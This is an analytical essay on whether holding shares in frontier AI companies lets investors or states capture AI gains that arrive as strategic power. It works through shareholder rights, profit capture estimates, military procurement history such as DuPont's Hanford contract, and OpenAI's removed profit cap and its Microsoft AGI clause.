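# Whether shares in a frontier AI company capture gains that arrive as strategic power

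## Shares, strategic power and the argument that links them

A frontier AI company trains AI models that are among the most capable available. Investors can buy part of such a company, either directly or through a listed parent such as Google's owner Alphabet, and some governments' investment funds already hold such shares. The companies hope to build transformative AI. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) defines this roughly as artificial general intelligence (AGI) capable enough to have profound effects on the economy, the labour market and national security. If the companies succeed, some of the gain will arrive as profit, and shares are the usual way to own a piece of a company's profit. Some of the gain may instead arrive as military strength, political influence or benefits that nobody pays for. Whether shareholders would get any of that depends first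 on what rights a share gives them.

### What a share gives its owner

A share is a residual claim, which means that shareholders own what is left after the company pays its staff, suppliers, lenders and taxes. According to *Stocks*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's guide for investors, when a bankrupt company sells its assets, bondholders are paid first, then holders of preferred stock (which usually has no votes), then ordinary or "common" shareholders, who get "whatever is left, which may be nothing". Shares also do so well when a company does because lenders get a fixed sum however large the profits grow, and the rest belongs to the shareholders.

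Money reaches shareholders through dividends or resale. According to FINRA's *Stocks*, a guide from the body that oversees American brokers, a company may pay dividends but doesn't have to. It can also cut or end them later. The AI company Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where the law leaves the decision to the directors. Shareholders there have no right to dividends, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 170*, an online law text. Fast-growing companies rarely pay dividends, and people buy their shares hoping to sell at a higher price. Resale still depends on expected profit, because the next buyer gets the same residual claim and will pay a lot for it only if profits look likely at some point.

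Most common shares also carry votes. By default under the Delaware Code, shareholders elect directors by plurality (the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority) and settle most other questions by a majority of the shares present at the meeting. A company can depart from one share, one vote, because the code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter allows classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers. In October 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public with its *Form S-1* (2026). According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the filing creates five classes of common stock, and only one is for sale.

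Shareholders have a narrow right to information. Public companies must usually publish quarterly and annual reports. A shareholder in a Delaware company can also demand to inspect certain records for a "proper purpose", meaning one reasonably related to the person's interest as a shareholder. The records listed in the Delaware Code include the charter and bylaws, minutes of board and shareholder meetings, papers that went to the board for its decisions, and three years of annual accounts. Courts had previously let such requests cover emails and text messages, but a 2025 amendment narrowed the right, according to *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025), a note by the law firm Cooley. A court can still order the company to produce other specific records if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential to the purpose.

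Model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI model, are not on that list. Nor does the inspection right let shareholders use the company's products, just as shareholders in a drug company still have to buy its medicines. An investor who wants an enforceable right to use a company's models or computing power (an access right) has to negotiate for it separately.

### Strategic power and other kinds of gain

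Strategic power is the ability to defend, coerce or influence other states, whether or not anyone pays for it. Bostrom describes how very capable AI systems could add to it by planning military operations and logistics, operating drones and robots, speeding up weapons research and carrying out cyber and information operations, even if nobody had designed them for war. Rapid economic growth could also add to it, since a large enough gap in economic development would probably become a gap in military power.

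Much strategic power is a positional good, meaning that its value depends on having more of it than others do. If two rival states both double the quality of their cyber defences and attacks, each has spent a great deal and neither is obviously safer. Wealth is mostly not positional, since a country whose income doubles can buy more medicine and housing even if its neighbour's income has doubled too.

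Gains from transformative AI differ in whether anyone pays for them and whether they change the balance of power between states. The simplest gains are those that customers buy. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere in the world, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) by Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025). That $20 is revenue, and shareholders have a claim on whatever remains of it after the company's costs.

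Other gains reach people who pay nothing, or much less than the benefit is worth to them. In their short summary of the GovAI report, which has the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis mention that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times. Similarly, if a health agency uses AI to spot an epidemic early, the people who avoid falling ill as a result will not pay anyone for it.

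The remaining gains are strategic. If a state uses an AI model to find weaknesses in a rival's power grid before the rival does, it gains leverage over the rival that does not appear in any company's accounts.

A single contract can produce all of these. Suppose a government pays $1 billion for a model and uses it in its hospitals and its cyber command. The company records $1 billion in revenue, patients live longer, and neighbouring states grow more cautious. Shareholders have a claim only on what remains of the $1 billion after costs.

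### Why people propose shares at all

Most countries have no frontier AI company and little prospect of one. Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that these countries have more to fear than the labs' own employees, who are "rich in equity". In June 2026 he told the interviewer Tom Reed that by default such countries get all the risk from AI and very little of the benefit.

Buying in looks like an obvious remedy. Bostrom proposes "open global investment", in which people, funds and governments around the world, including America's rivals, could buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. A 2026 newsletter essay from Forethought, a research group, addresses middle powers: states with real economic or diplomatic weight that do not lead in AI, such as the UK, Japan or South Korea. It suggests that they put "billions or trillions" into the leading companies once these list on a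 stock exchange. (An international AGI project with states as members is a further option, and Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws on Intelsat, the satellite consortium, for its design.)

These proposals differ on what the shares are for. Bostrom's investors get profits and votes. In the Forethought essay, the middle powers invest in return for guaranteed access to the models, which the essay treats as their biggest lever. It even expresses the hope that AI companies will capture only a small part of the economic surplus from AI, which suggests that the investment is not meant mainly to earn dividends. Leicht would rather fund the economic transition from corporate income tax than from equity stakes. That works best for the countries where AI companies book their profits, for now mostly the United States.

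In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen (2024) asks what the US government might offer other states in exchange for cooperation on AI. Justen distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly as it was, from power-sharing, which significantly empowers the receiver and so changes that balance. Financial investments are Justen's standard example of benefit-sharing. Unmonitored access to the best American models would count as power-sharing, and so would seats with real decision-making power.

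Justen admits that the line between financial benefits and power-sharing is blurry, because "very lucrative, irrevocable" financial benefits start to look like power-sharing. Shares would have to be both lucrative and irrevocable to qualify. A stake that pays little won't change any balance of power, and neither will a fortune that the host state (the state whose law and force reach the company, its staff and its data centres) can cancel when relations worsen.

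The GovAI report classifies shares in much the same way. Dennis and colleagues divide the options for spreading AI's benefits into sharing the resources for building AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing financial proceeds. The last category includes company shares. One version is an international "AI Growth Bond", under which a public body would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and pass the dividends on to other countries. The fund's value would rise with that of AI companies, and so presumably with the disruption AI causes, which makes it a kind of insurance. Another advantage is that recipients can spend the money on anything. But Clare and colleagues warn that money may do little for countries worried about depending on foreign AI or lacking a say in how it develops.

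### The argument in five premises

Someone who recommends shares as a way to take part in the gains from transformative AI is relying on a chain of claims, usually without listing them:

1. The gains appear in the company's revenue, because someone pays for them.
2. Enough of that revenue remains as profit after costs and competition.
3. The shareholder's part survives profit caps (limits on an investor's total return) and dilution (the fall in an owner's percentage when the company issues new shares to others).
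4. The company and the host state honour the claim.
5. The money buys what the owner wants.

A pension fund can take the last premise for granted because it wants money, but a defence ministry can't. If the United States respected every foreign shareholder's property but banned the export of the most capable models, the ministry would receive its dividends but couldn't use them to buy the models it most wanted. Bostrom concedes that wide shareholding "would not guarantee" other states' geostrategic position if the US restricted such exports. He claims only that rivals would do better with shares than without them, since they would at least take part in the economic upside and have some say in the company.

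A shareholder might get something other than money in two ways, through voting power or through direct access to the technology. An AI company chooses which products to develop, who can buy them and on what conditions, and an owner with enough votes could influence those choices even if the company never made a profit. A country with a firm right to run the best models on its own military and scientific problems has the capability itself and doesn't need to buy it with dividends. The Forethought essay calls for roughly this kind of access, on the same commercial terms that American companies get and with comparable access for allied militaries.

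Both routes remain subject to the host state. It can block a sale that the shareholders have voted for, and Justen notes that when access is through an online interface, whoever controls the model can cut the user off at any time.

### How partial losses compound

None of the five premises has to fail completely for the argument to get into trouble. Take a country that owns 1% of a company whose technology is worth $1,000 billion a year to its paying customers. A hopeful finance minister might put the country's part at $10 billion. Now suppose that customers pay half of what the technology is worth to them, that 40% of the revenue remains as profit, that dilution leaves the country with 70% of its original stake, that the host state's taxes and restrictions take a fifth of the payout, and that a tenth of the money's usefulness disappears because some of what the country wants is not on the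 market:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.10

The $10 billion has become about $1 billion. The fractions are invented, and a reader can swap in better ones, but the losses would still compound. Even if four-fifths of the value survived each step, the country would end up with about a third of what the minister expected. If none survived any one step, the country would get nothing.

Multiplying averages like this is also a problem because the steps are probably not independent. Bostrom thinks AI companies become more tempting targets for nationalisation as their profits and their importance to national security grow. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, the stake earns $10 billion and the host state honours the claim in full. In the other, it earns $100 billion and the host state honours half. Average earnings are $55 billion and the average rate of payment is 75%, so multiplying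 them gives about $41 billion. The true average payout is $30 billion, because the state honours less of the claim when the stake earns more.

All of these calculations start from what the technology is worth to paying customers, so they leave out free benefits and strategic power. The free benefits matter little to the case for or against shares, since a country's people can download a free model whether or not their government owns stock. Omitting strategic power is more serious, because one state's gain can be another's loss. A country could collect its full $10 billion and still end the year weaker if the same models strengthened the host state's armed forces by more than $10 billion could offset.

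## Gains that never reach a company's profits

In the invented example of the 1% stake, customers paid half of what the technology was worth to them, and the company kept 40% of that revenue as profit. So a fifth of the value became profit. That fraction is the capture share:

capture share = profit ÷ total value created

The total includes what users gain beyond the price they pay and what other people gain without paying. (Subtracting the company's costs from the total first would raise the company's fraction in the example from 20% to 29%.) Anyone who accepts the first two premises of the argument for shares is betting that this fraction is fairly large, but the best-known estimate is about 2%.

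### What innovators usually keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy Revised*, Nordhaus (2005) studied the American economy outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Schumpeterian profits are the profits firms earn by keeping some of the return on an innovation. Nordhaus concluded that producers had captured only a tiny fraction of the benefits of technological progress and that consumers got most of the rest. The figure people usually quote for the producers' share, 2.2%, comes from a 2004 version of the work.

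Nobody can add up the worth of every invention in half a century, so Nordhaus used productivity and profits to infer how the gains were divided. When firms learn to make the same goods with less labour and capital, their costs fall. Customers get the whole gain if prices fall just as far. If prices fall more slowly than costs, firms keep the difference as profit, and their margins should widen as productivity grows, but Nordhaus found very little such widening.

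The 2004 version splits the estimate into two parts. Innovators start by keeping about 7% of the gain, and competitors then wear that profit away at about 20% a year, a rate that Nordhaus judged reasonable rather than measured. The gain to society, meanwhile, goes on indefinitely. If investors discount future money at 10% a year, a profit that shrinks by 20% a year is worth a third of one that lasts for ever, which gives

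0.07 × 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.20) ≈ 0.023

or roughly Nordhaus's figure. Slower imitation would help less than one might expect. Even if no competitor ever caught up, the innovator would keep only 7%, because customers got most of the gain from the start.

Nordhaus blamed the 1990s bubble in "new economy" shares on what he called the alchemist fallacy. An alchemist who learned to turn lead into gold would stay rich only until others learned to do it too, because gold would then cost about as much as lead. Similarly, investors can be right that a technology will be enormously valuable but wrong that its makers will keep the value.

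A small share of an enormous gain can still be a lot of money. If AI raised the world's output by $10 trillion a year, 2.2% of that would be $220 billion, and a country with a claim to 1% of the profits would get $2.2 billion a year before any of the later losses. With the 20% from the invented example, it would get $20 billion. The 2.2% is an average over an innovation's whole life, so the share would be higher in the early years and lower in the later ones.

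### Why an AI monopoly might keep more

The estimate is also an average over a whole economy, in which most firms had competitors. A company that alone sold the most capable AI would capture a much larger share of the value. In the simplest textbook case, demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, each extra use costs almost nothing to supply, and everyone pays the same price. The monopolist's profit is half the value the product could have created. Customers keep a quarter, and the last quarter is never created because the price puts some of them off. The monopolist therefore captures two-thirds of the value that is created. It could get closer to all of it by charging each customer what the product is worth to them.

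*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how such a monopoly might arise. If one company's AI could train its successors without human help, a small lead could grow until no rival's product was worth buying. Such a company would keep more of the gain at first, and lose that profit more slowly, than Nordhaus estimated for companies in the past. If it initially kept 30% of the gain and lost only 2% of that profit a year, the same formula would give a capture share of 25%, more than ten times the historical average.

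Nvidia already earns something like monopoly profits in the AI industry, but it does so by selling chips. It had revenue of $130 billion in its 2025 financial year and, according to Gertz and Kilcrease, kept 56% of it as net profit, about five times the average rate for large American companies. That margin doesn't measure the share of the chips' value that Nvidia captures, since its customers presumably expect to get more from the chips than they pay for them. Still, suppliers to the AI industry evidently don't all have to sell at cost. Nvidia's position may not last, because other designers had about a third of the AI chip market by the end of 2025.

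### What competition leaves to the AI companies

Forethought's essay on middle powers argues that AI companies will capture a small share of the surplus from AI (the value left over after costs). To create economic value, AI has to be combined with other inputs, such as factories, physical labour, expert know-how, supplier relationships and trusted brands, and the owners of these inputs will want part of the surplus. If several AI companies sell similar models, a manufacturer can bargain for a better deal by threatening to switch, while an AI company can't so easily find another manufacturer with the same plant and customers. The essay adds that makers of general-purpose technologies, which have uses across most of the economy, have often captured only a small fraction of the surplus.

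The essay also argues that most of these inputs are outside the United States, so most of the surplus could end up outside it too. If that's right, a middle power might gain more from using AI in its own factories than from any stake it could afford in an AI company.

I find the part about competition more convincing than the part about inputs, and the essay itself labels the whole argument optimistic.

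The same essay imagines the United States producing 99% of world output, which could hardly happen if foreign factories and expertise stayed scarce. An AI system that can design a production line and direct the robots on it reduces the value of knowing how to run one. The inputs argument is therefore strongest in the early years, while AI still depends on workers and factories it can't replace.

Gertz and Kilcrease judged in May 2026 that frontier models probably didn't yet earn back the cost of developing and running them. A new model has only a few months to make money before a competitor releases a better one and someone else gives away a similarly good open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Open-weight models have about 30% of the market and cost users roughly 90% less. Prices for using AI models have held fairly steady while the models have become far better, so customers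 have got the improvement almost free, as Nordhaus's account would predict.

Others are more pessimistic about the model business. *Up the Stack*, a paper on the AI as Normal Technology website, argues that competition will push the price of using a model towards the cost of running it, and that AI companies are more likely to find lasting profits in products built on top of the models. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* attributes the problem to both customers, who can switch models instantly, and suppliers, each of which has a monopoly in its own layer of the industry.

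Shareholders have reasons to expect better than this. Training a frontier model takes computing power and talent that few companies can get. The leading companies and the White House are also trying to stop distillation, in which some cheap imitators learn from the leaders' outputs. Gertz and Kilcrease think the most likely outcome is a market with high barriers to entry and no entrenched winner. That would probably put the capture share above Nordhaus's 2% and well below the monopolist's two-thirds.

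A company could also use its model itself instead of selling access. Gertz and Kilcrease point out that if the model were very good at picking stocks, the company might make more money by trading on its advice. Shareholders would then have a claim on gains that did not come from customers.

### Strategic assets and their owners

The estimates so far concern economic value. For gains in strategic power, the most useful account is Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*. They ask which goods and technologies need attention from the top of government, and answer with a formula:

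strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is an effect on other people that the asset's owner has no reason to take into account. "Nationalization" here means the degree to which that effect helps or hurts one country relative to its rivals, not the seizure of companies. Because the three terms are multiplied, an asset that scores zero on any of them isn't strategic. An infantry platoon needs machine guns, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so they aren't strategic.

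By this definition, every strategic asset has some effect that its owners ignore when they decide what to build and sell. It can still be a good investment. Aircraft engines are strategic because making them takes know-how accumulated over decades, which keeps newcomers out and lets established makers earn high profits. Nineteenth-century railways were less good for investors. They let workers move, factories grow and farmers sell food in distant cities, but the railway companies couldn't charge for all of those benefits.

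Ding and Dafoe think AI resembles both, but that its resemblance to railways and electricity matters most. The benefits spread so widely, and take so long to arrive, that private investors will struggle to capture most of them. They were writing before ChatGPT, and the wait now looks shorter than they expected. But the spread of the benefits is as much of a problem for investors as it was in 2021.

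Strategic power can even reduce profits. Before the Second World War, Japan depended on the United States for 80% of its oil, and the American embargo of 1941 had devastating effects on its armed forces. The embargo gave the United States leverage, but American oil companies lost a large customer. Limits on selling advanced chips to China work in a similar way. China is a lucrative market, and if the policy succeeds, the United States keeps its lead because Nvidia has forgone sales. Nvidia's shareholders bear part of that loss and have no claim on the lead it helps to preserve.

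### A market with one buyer

Sometimes the state does pay for a strategic gain, by ordering the technology that produces it. The price then depends heavily on the state's position as a buyer. A company can normally look for other customers, but one that builds a weapon may have only one customer, because its government decides who else can buy it.

Something nobody has made before also has no market price, so governments often pay for it according to cost. Under a cost-plus contract, the government reimburses the contractor's expenses and adds a fee. Some American contracts in the First World War set the fee as a percentage of what the contractor spent, so contractors could raise their profits by spending more. *Acquisition in World War II*, a history of American military buying, mentions the problems this caused and the Excess Profits Act that Congress passed in 1917 against profiteering.

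In the Second World War the government relied on contracts that covered a company's costs and added a fee fixed in advance. *The Jetmakers*, a history of the American aircraft industry, says this worked comparatively well. After 1945 the government planned to use such contracts early in a programme, when nobody could estimate costs to within 30%, and to negotiate fixed prices for later production runs. American law has long banned percentage-of-cost contracts and capped the fixed fee, at 15% of the estimated cost for research and development and 10% for most other work.

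A government can also take away the seller's right to refuse. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, American presidents have required companies to accept defence orders and fill them before others. The company can still charge what it charges for comparable work, but it can't charge extra because the government is desperate. According to the *Manhattan District History* (1947), the pace of the atomic bomb project in the Second World War depended largely on this kind of priority over other orders.

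Now suppose a state pays cost plus 10% for an AI system that can disable a rival's air defences. The system costs $20 billion to develop, so the fee is $2 billion, and the owner of 1% of the company has a claim on $20 million of it before tax. If the state would otherwise have had to spend $500 billion on aircraft, ships and missiles to change the military balance as much, it is $478 billion better off after paying $22 billion for the system. The capture share is 0.4%, and the state gains about $24,000 for every dollar that goes to the 1% shareholder.

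The $500 billion figure is invented, but the fee doesn't depend on it. If the system were worth ten times as much to the state, the fee would still be $2 billion. If better AI tools halved the cost of developing the next version, a 10% fee on that version would also halve, so a company whose technology makes things cheaper has particular reason to avoid fees set as a percentage of cost.

A shareholder that is itself a state weakened by the change fares worse. If it had to spend $50 billion to restore its position, its $20 million would cover 1/2,500 of that.

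Governments don't buy everything this way. A ministry that takes out ordinary software subscriptions may pay about what a bank pays, and the company then earns its usual margin. A contractor can also learn things at public expense that improve its commercial products. But those benefits may go to other companies. Ding and Dafoe give the example of ARPAnet, a computer network that the American military funded to keep information flowing after a nuclear attack. ARPAnet stimulated technologies that became critical to the internet, and many companies that had no part in building ARPAnet have since profited from those technologies.

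### DuPont's dollar

In late 1942 the American government asked the chemical company DuPont to build and run a plant that would make plutonium for an atomic bomb. According to the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, a document between the two, DuPont emphasised its complete inexperience and suggested that the government compare other processes before deciding. The government asked again, and when DuPont was still reluctant, it insisted. DuPont signed on 21 December. The plant at Hanford, in Washington State, was supposed to produce about a pound of plutonium a day, but by September 1943 scientists had made four-millionths of a pound.

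General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, described the terms of DuPont's contract in a memoir passage reprinted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial* (2025). The government covered the costs and took on all the liability because no group of insurers could. DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, wanted no profit and no patent rights, but the contract legally had to include a fee, so it specified one dollar. Groves recalled that the government paid it soon after Japan's defeat, and that auditors then noticed the contract hadn't run its full term and asked DuPont to return 33 cents. TIME's *How to Make a Buck* dates the payment several years later, just before DuPont announced that it would build a hydrogen-bomb plant for a second dollar.

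TIME put the cost of Hanford at $350 million, so a 10% fee would have been $35 million. DuPont's actual fee of one dollar came to less than a thousandth of a cent for each of the 122,000 stockholders it had by the time of the second contract. The whole Manhattan Project cost about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history. For four years afterwards, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs.

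The patents might have been worth more to shareholders than any fee, because DuPont could have charged for their use in civilian nuclear power. Other contractors couldn't count on keeping their patents either. The *Manhattan District History* describes a presidential directive to control the project through patents, after which officials added a clause to all new contracts assigning patent rights to the government and began renegotiating the old ones.

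DuPont itself asked for the one-dollar fee. The company was still sensitive to accusations that it had profiteered in the First World War, and the government would presumably have paid an ordinary fee. The case shows that a company's directors can have good reasons to give up the profit on strategic work, and that the shareholders then get nothing from it, however important the work turns out to be. AI companies could have similar reasons, since Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations with stated missions beyond profit.

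DuPont didn't obviously earn much goodwill, either. When the company accepted the second dollar, the government was pursuing three antitrust suits to break it up.

### When a company could charge more

A defender of shares could reply that DuPont had competitors and felt guilty, while a company with a unique AI capability might have neither reason to accept cost plus 10%. A negotiated price can fall anywhere between the seller's cost and the value to the buyer, which in the earlier example are $20 billion and $500 billion. If the two sides split the difference, the state pays $260 billion and the company makes a $240 billion profit. The 1% shareholder then gets $2.4 billion instead of $20 million.

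This is a good reply, and Nordhaus's average doesn't rule it out, but it requires the capability to be unique or close to it. Suppose a second company could build a system worth $450 billion to the state, also at a cost of $20 billion, and would sell it for little more than it cost to build. The state could gain about $430 billion by buying that system, so it would pay the leader at most $70 billion. The leader's profit can't exceed $50 billion, which is the value of its lead over the competitor. Gertz and Kilcrease count three American companies at the frontier, with others close behind, and they release new models within weeks or days of each other. A lead of a few months might still be worth a great deal in a war or a crisis, but in peacetime a government could usually wait.

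The company also has to be able to refuse the state's order, which is hard if the state can compel it to accept, or can seize or tax the company afterwards. Gertz and Kilcrease argue that a monopolist on which the whole of society depended would have real leverage against government constraints. The evidence so far comes from less dominant companies and suggests that they lack such leverage. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over safeguards on how the government could use Anthropic's models, and according to Forethought the government threatened to destroy the company. A company that risks this by refusing certain uses would probably also risk it by demanding $240 billion.

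Finally, a company can sustain a high price more easily if the state has to keep buying. Ding and Dafoe distinguish goods like oil, which a country must keep buying, from technologies like nuclear weapons, which it doesn't. AI could be either kind. While a model runs on the company's own computers and needs frequent replacement, the government depends on a continuing supply, and the company can raise its price at each renewal. If the government holds its own copy of the model weights that is good enough for its purposes, the company can't make any more profitable sales to it.

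## Profit caps

A company's profits normally belong to its shareholders in proportion to their shares, however large those profits grow. But from 2019 to 2025, OpenAI limited how much each investor could ever receive and promised the rest to a nonprofit. That cap is gone, and Anthropic and Alphabet never had one, so someone who buys shares in a frontier AI company today doesn't face a cap. Still, OpenAI's cap would have taken money from investors only in futures where AI changed the world, and its removal is good evidence that such promises don't last long.

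### How OpenAI's cap worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and soon wanted billions of dollars for computing power and staff. To raise the money, it set up a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees became limited partners, which meant they had a financial stake but didn't run the company.

Each partner's cap was a multiple of their investment, negotiated in advance. First-round investors, who included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, could get back at most 100 times what they put in. Microsoft was not part of that round, according to Fortune (2019). OpenAI expected later investors to accept lower multiples because they would take less risk. In 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly said the cap for new investors had fallen to single digits.

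All returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed its investors and staff, so most of the money would have gone to the nonprofit. An investor who had reached the cap was like a lender who had been repaid, and the nonprofit was like an ordinary shareholder.

The nonprofit's board also controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could hold stakes in the partnership, and only members without stakes could vote on payouts or other questions where investors' interests might conflict with OpenAI's mission. Investors signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake.

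Microsoft invested in a later subsidiary, OpenAI Global, LLC, whose operating agreement opened with a blunter warning that investors could lose everything they put in, and that the company might never make a profit and was not obliged to. According to the agreement, investors would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

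The remark about money has a serious meaning. If AI systems can do nearly all work, many goods might become so cheap that an extra billion dollars hardly improves anyone's life. Things that stay scarce, such as land, political influence and safety from attack, might go to whoever controls the AI systems rather than to the highest bidder. Property law could also change. An investor could then receive the full 100 times their investment but be able to buy less with it than they expected.

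### When the cap takes effect

The rule for a single investor is short:

payout = the smaller of (uncapped return) and (cap × money invested)

TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, for which a 100-times cap matters only after the stake has returned $1 billion. With three possible outcomes, the investor and the nonprofit would divide the money like this:

| Uncapped return | Worth without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
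|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | $200 million | $200 million | nothing |
| 100 times | $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| 1,000 times | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

A hundredfold cap would not affect a twentyfold return, which would delight most investors, but it would take away nine-tenths of a thousandfold return. In 2019, a return that large was hard to imagine unless AI transformed the economy.

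An unlikely but very large return can account for most of a stake's expected value. Suppose an investor with a $10 million stake thinks there is a 74% chance of losing everything, a 25% chance of a twentyfold return and a 1% chance of a thousandfold return. Without a cap, the stake's expected value is $150 million, of which $100 million comes from the 1% chance. Capping returns at a hundredfold would affect only that 1% case, but it would reduce the expected value by three-fifths, to $60 million.

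Profit caps matter a great deal to a country that buys shares as insurance against transformative AI, because they limit the payout in the outcome it is insuring against. A capped share is like fire insurance that pays for a burnt kitchen in full but only a tenth of the cost of a burnt house. An ordinary investor might not mind giving up a thousandfold return, having never seriously counted on one.

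The cap can take effect even if AI is not transformative, because it is a multiple of what the investor paid. Ignoring dilution, someone who invested when OpenAI was worth $3 billion would have reached a cap of 100 times at $300 billion, which was OpenAI's valuation by the spring of 2025. Someone who invested at $30 billion with a cap of seven times would have reached it at $210 billion. AI had not transformed the world by then, although many investors paying those prices presumably expected that it would.

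A buyer today would pay a much higher price. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) gives OpenAI's target valuation in December 2026 as $1.25 trillion. A 100-times cap on shares bought at that price would take effect at a valuation of $125 trillion, roughly the world's annual output. A new cap would need a far lower multiple to collect anything for the public.

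### Ordinary shares in place of the cap

OpenAI began to loosen the cap before abolishing it. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would reach about 620 times after ten years.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would drop the cap. Its letter, *Evolving OpenAI's Structure* (2025), said the capped structure had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many strong AGI companies.

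Competition among many AI companies is an odd reason to remove a cap of 100 times the original investment, because their profits will seldom reach it and keeping it costs investors little. Removing the cap is worth most to investors if one company comes to dominate. Competition is a better reason to remove the single-digit caps on later investors' returns, which ordinary commercial success could reach. Shares that buyers understood also made it easier to raise money.

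The change took effect on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and still controls the company. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft roughly 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of them now own the same kind of stock, with no cap on its value.

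Whether the nonprofit got a good deal depends on how well OpenAI does. If the old caps had added up to $300 billion (an invented figure) and the company paid out $200 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, but its 26% stake would bring it $52 billion. With a $10 trillion payout, it would have received $9.7 trillion under the caps, compared with $2.6 trillion from its shares. The two arrangements give it the same amount when the total payout is about $405 billion. OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, emphasised that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources before AGI arrived. That is a real advantage, but the nonprofit gave up most of its claim on the extreme outcomes in exchange.

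*OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely, who used assumptions from the economist Anton Korinek to estimate that OpenAI would be worth $30.9 trillion if it had built AGI. Lovely calculated that under the caps Microsoft would have received less than 1% of this, or at most $309 billion, and the nonprofit would have received the overwhelming majority. With ordinary shares and no further dilution, Microsoft's 27% would be worth $8.3 trillion. The division of the money doesn't depend on the exact valuation, which deserves little weight.

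The foundation kept a small part of its old claim in the form of a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. It pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the further the price is above that level, the more shares the foundation gets. The usual formula for a warrant of this kind is

shares received = shares covered × (final price − set price) ÷ final price

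The foundation gets half of the shares the warrant covers if the price rises twentyfold, and 99% of them if the price rises a thousandfold. OpenAI's description doesn't give the number of shares covered, which makes the warrant hard to value. Whatever the number, the foundation's stake in the company levels off as the price climbs, while under the caps it kept growing towards 100%.

### Microsoft and the AGI clause

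Microsoft's claim on OpenAI had a second limit, based on technology rather than money. In 2019 Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), so in principle it could have declared AGI and ended its largest backer's rights to new technology.

The agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced alongside the restructuring made this much less likely. An independent panel of experts now had to verify any declaration of AGI, and the consequences differed from one right to another:

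- Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, subject to safety guardrails.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. The model weights did not count as research, so Microsoft kept its rights to those.
- Its exclusive rights, including the exclusive right to host OpenAI's models for other companies' software, lasted until AGI.
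- OpenAI would go on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.

Microsoft could have lost its exclusive rights and revenue payments when OpenAI reached AGI and still kept its 27% of the stock. The AGI clause came closer than the profit cap to addressing strategic power, because it concerned who could use the technology.

In a joint statement in February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for establishing it were unchanged (Willison 2026). Around then Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft suggested it might dispute the deal between Amazon and OpenAI but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced new terms. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through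 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage as before and up to a fixed total. Willison and Directions on Microsoft both read this as the end of the AGI clause. The companies don't seem to have amended the agreement again by early December 2026.

Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue is now capped too. Microsoft receives 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. The companies did not publish the cap, but The Information reported that it is $38 billion, according to The Standard's *OpenAI Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at US38 billion*. At 20%, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* mentions an estimate that the cap will save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030.

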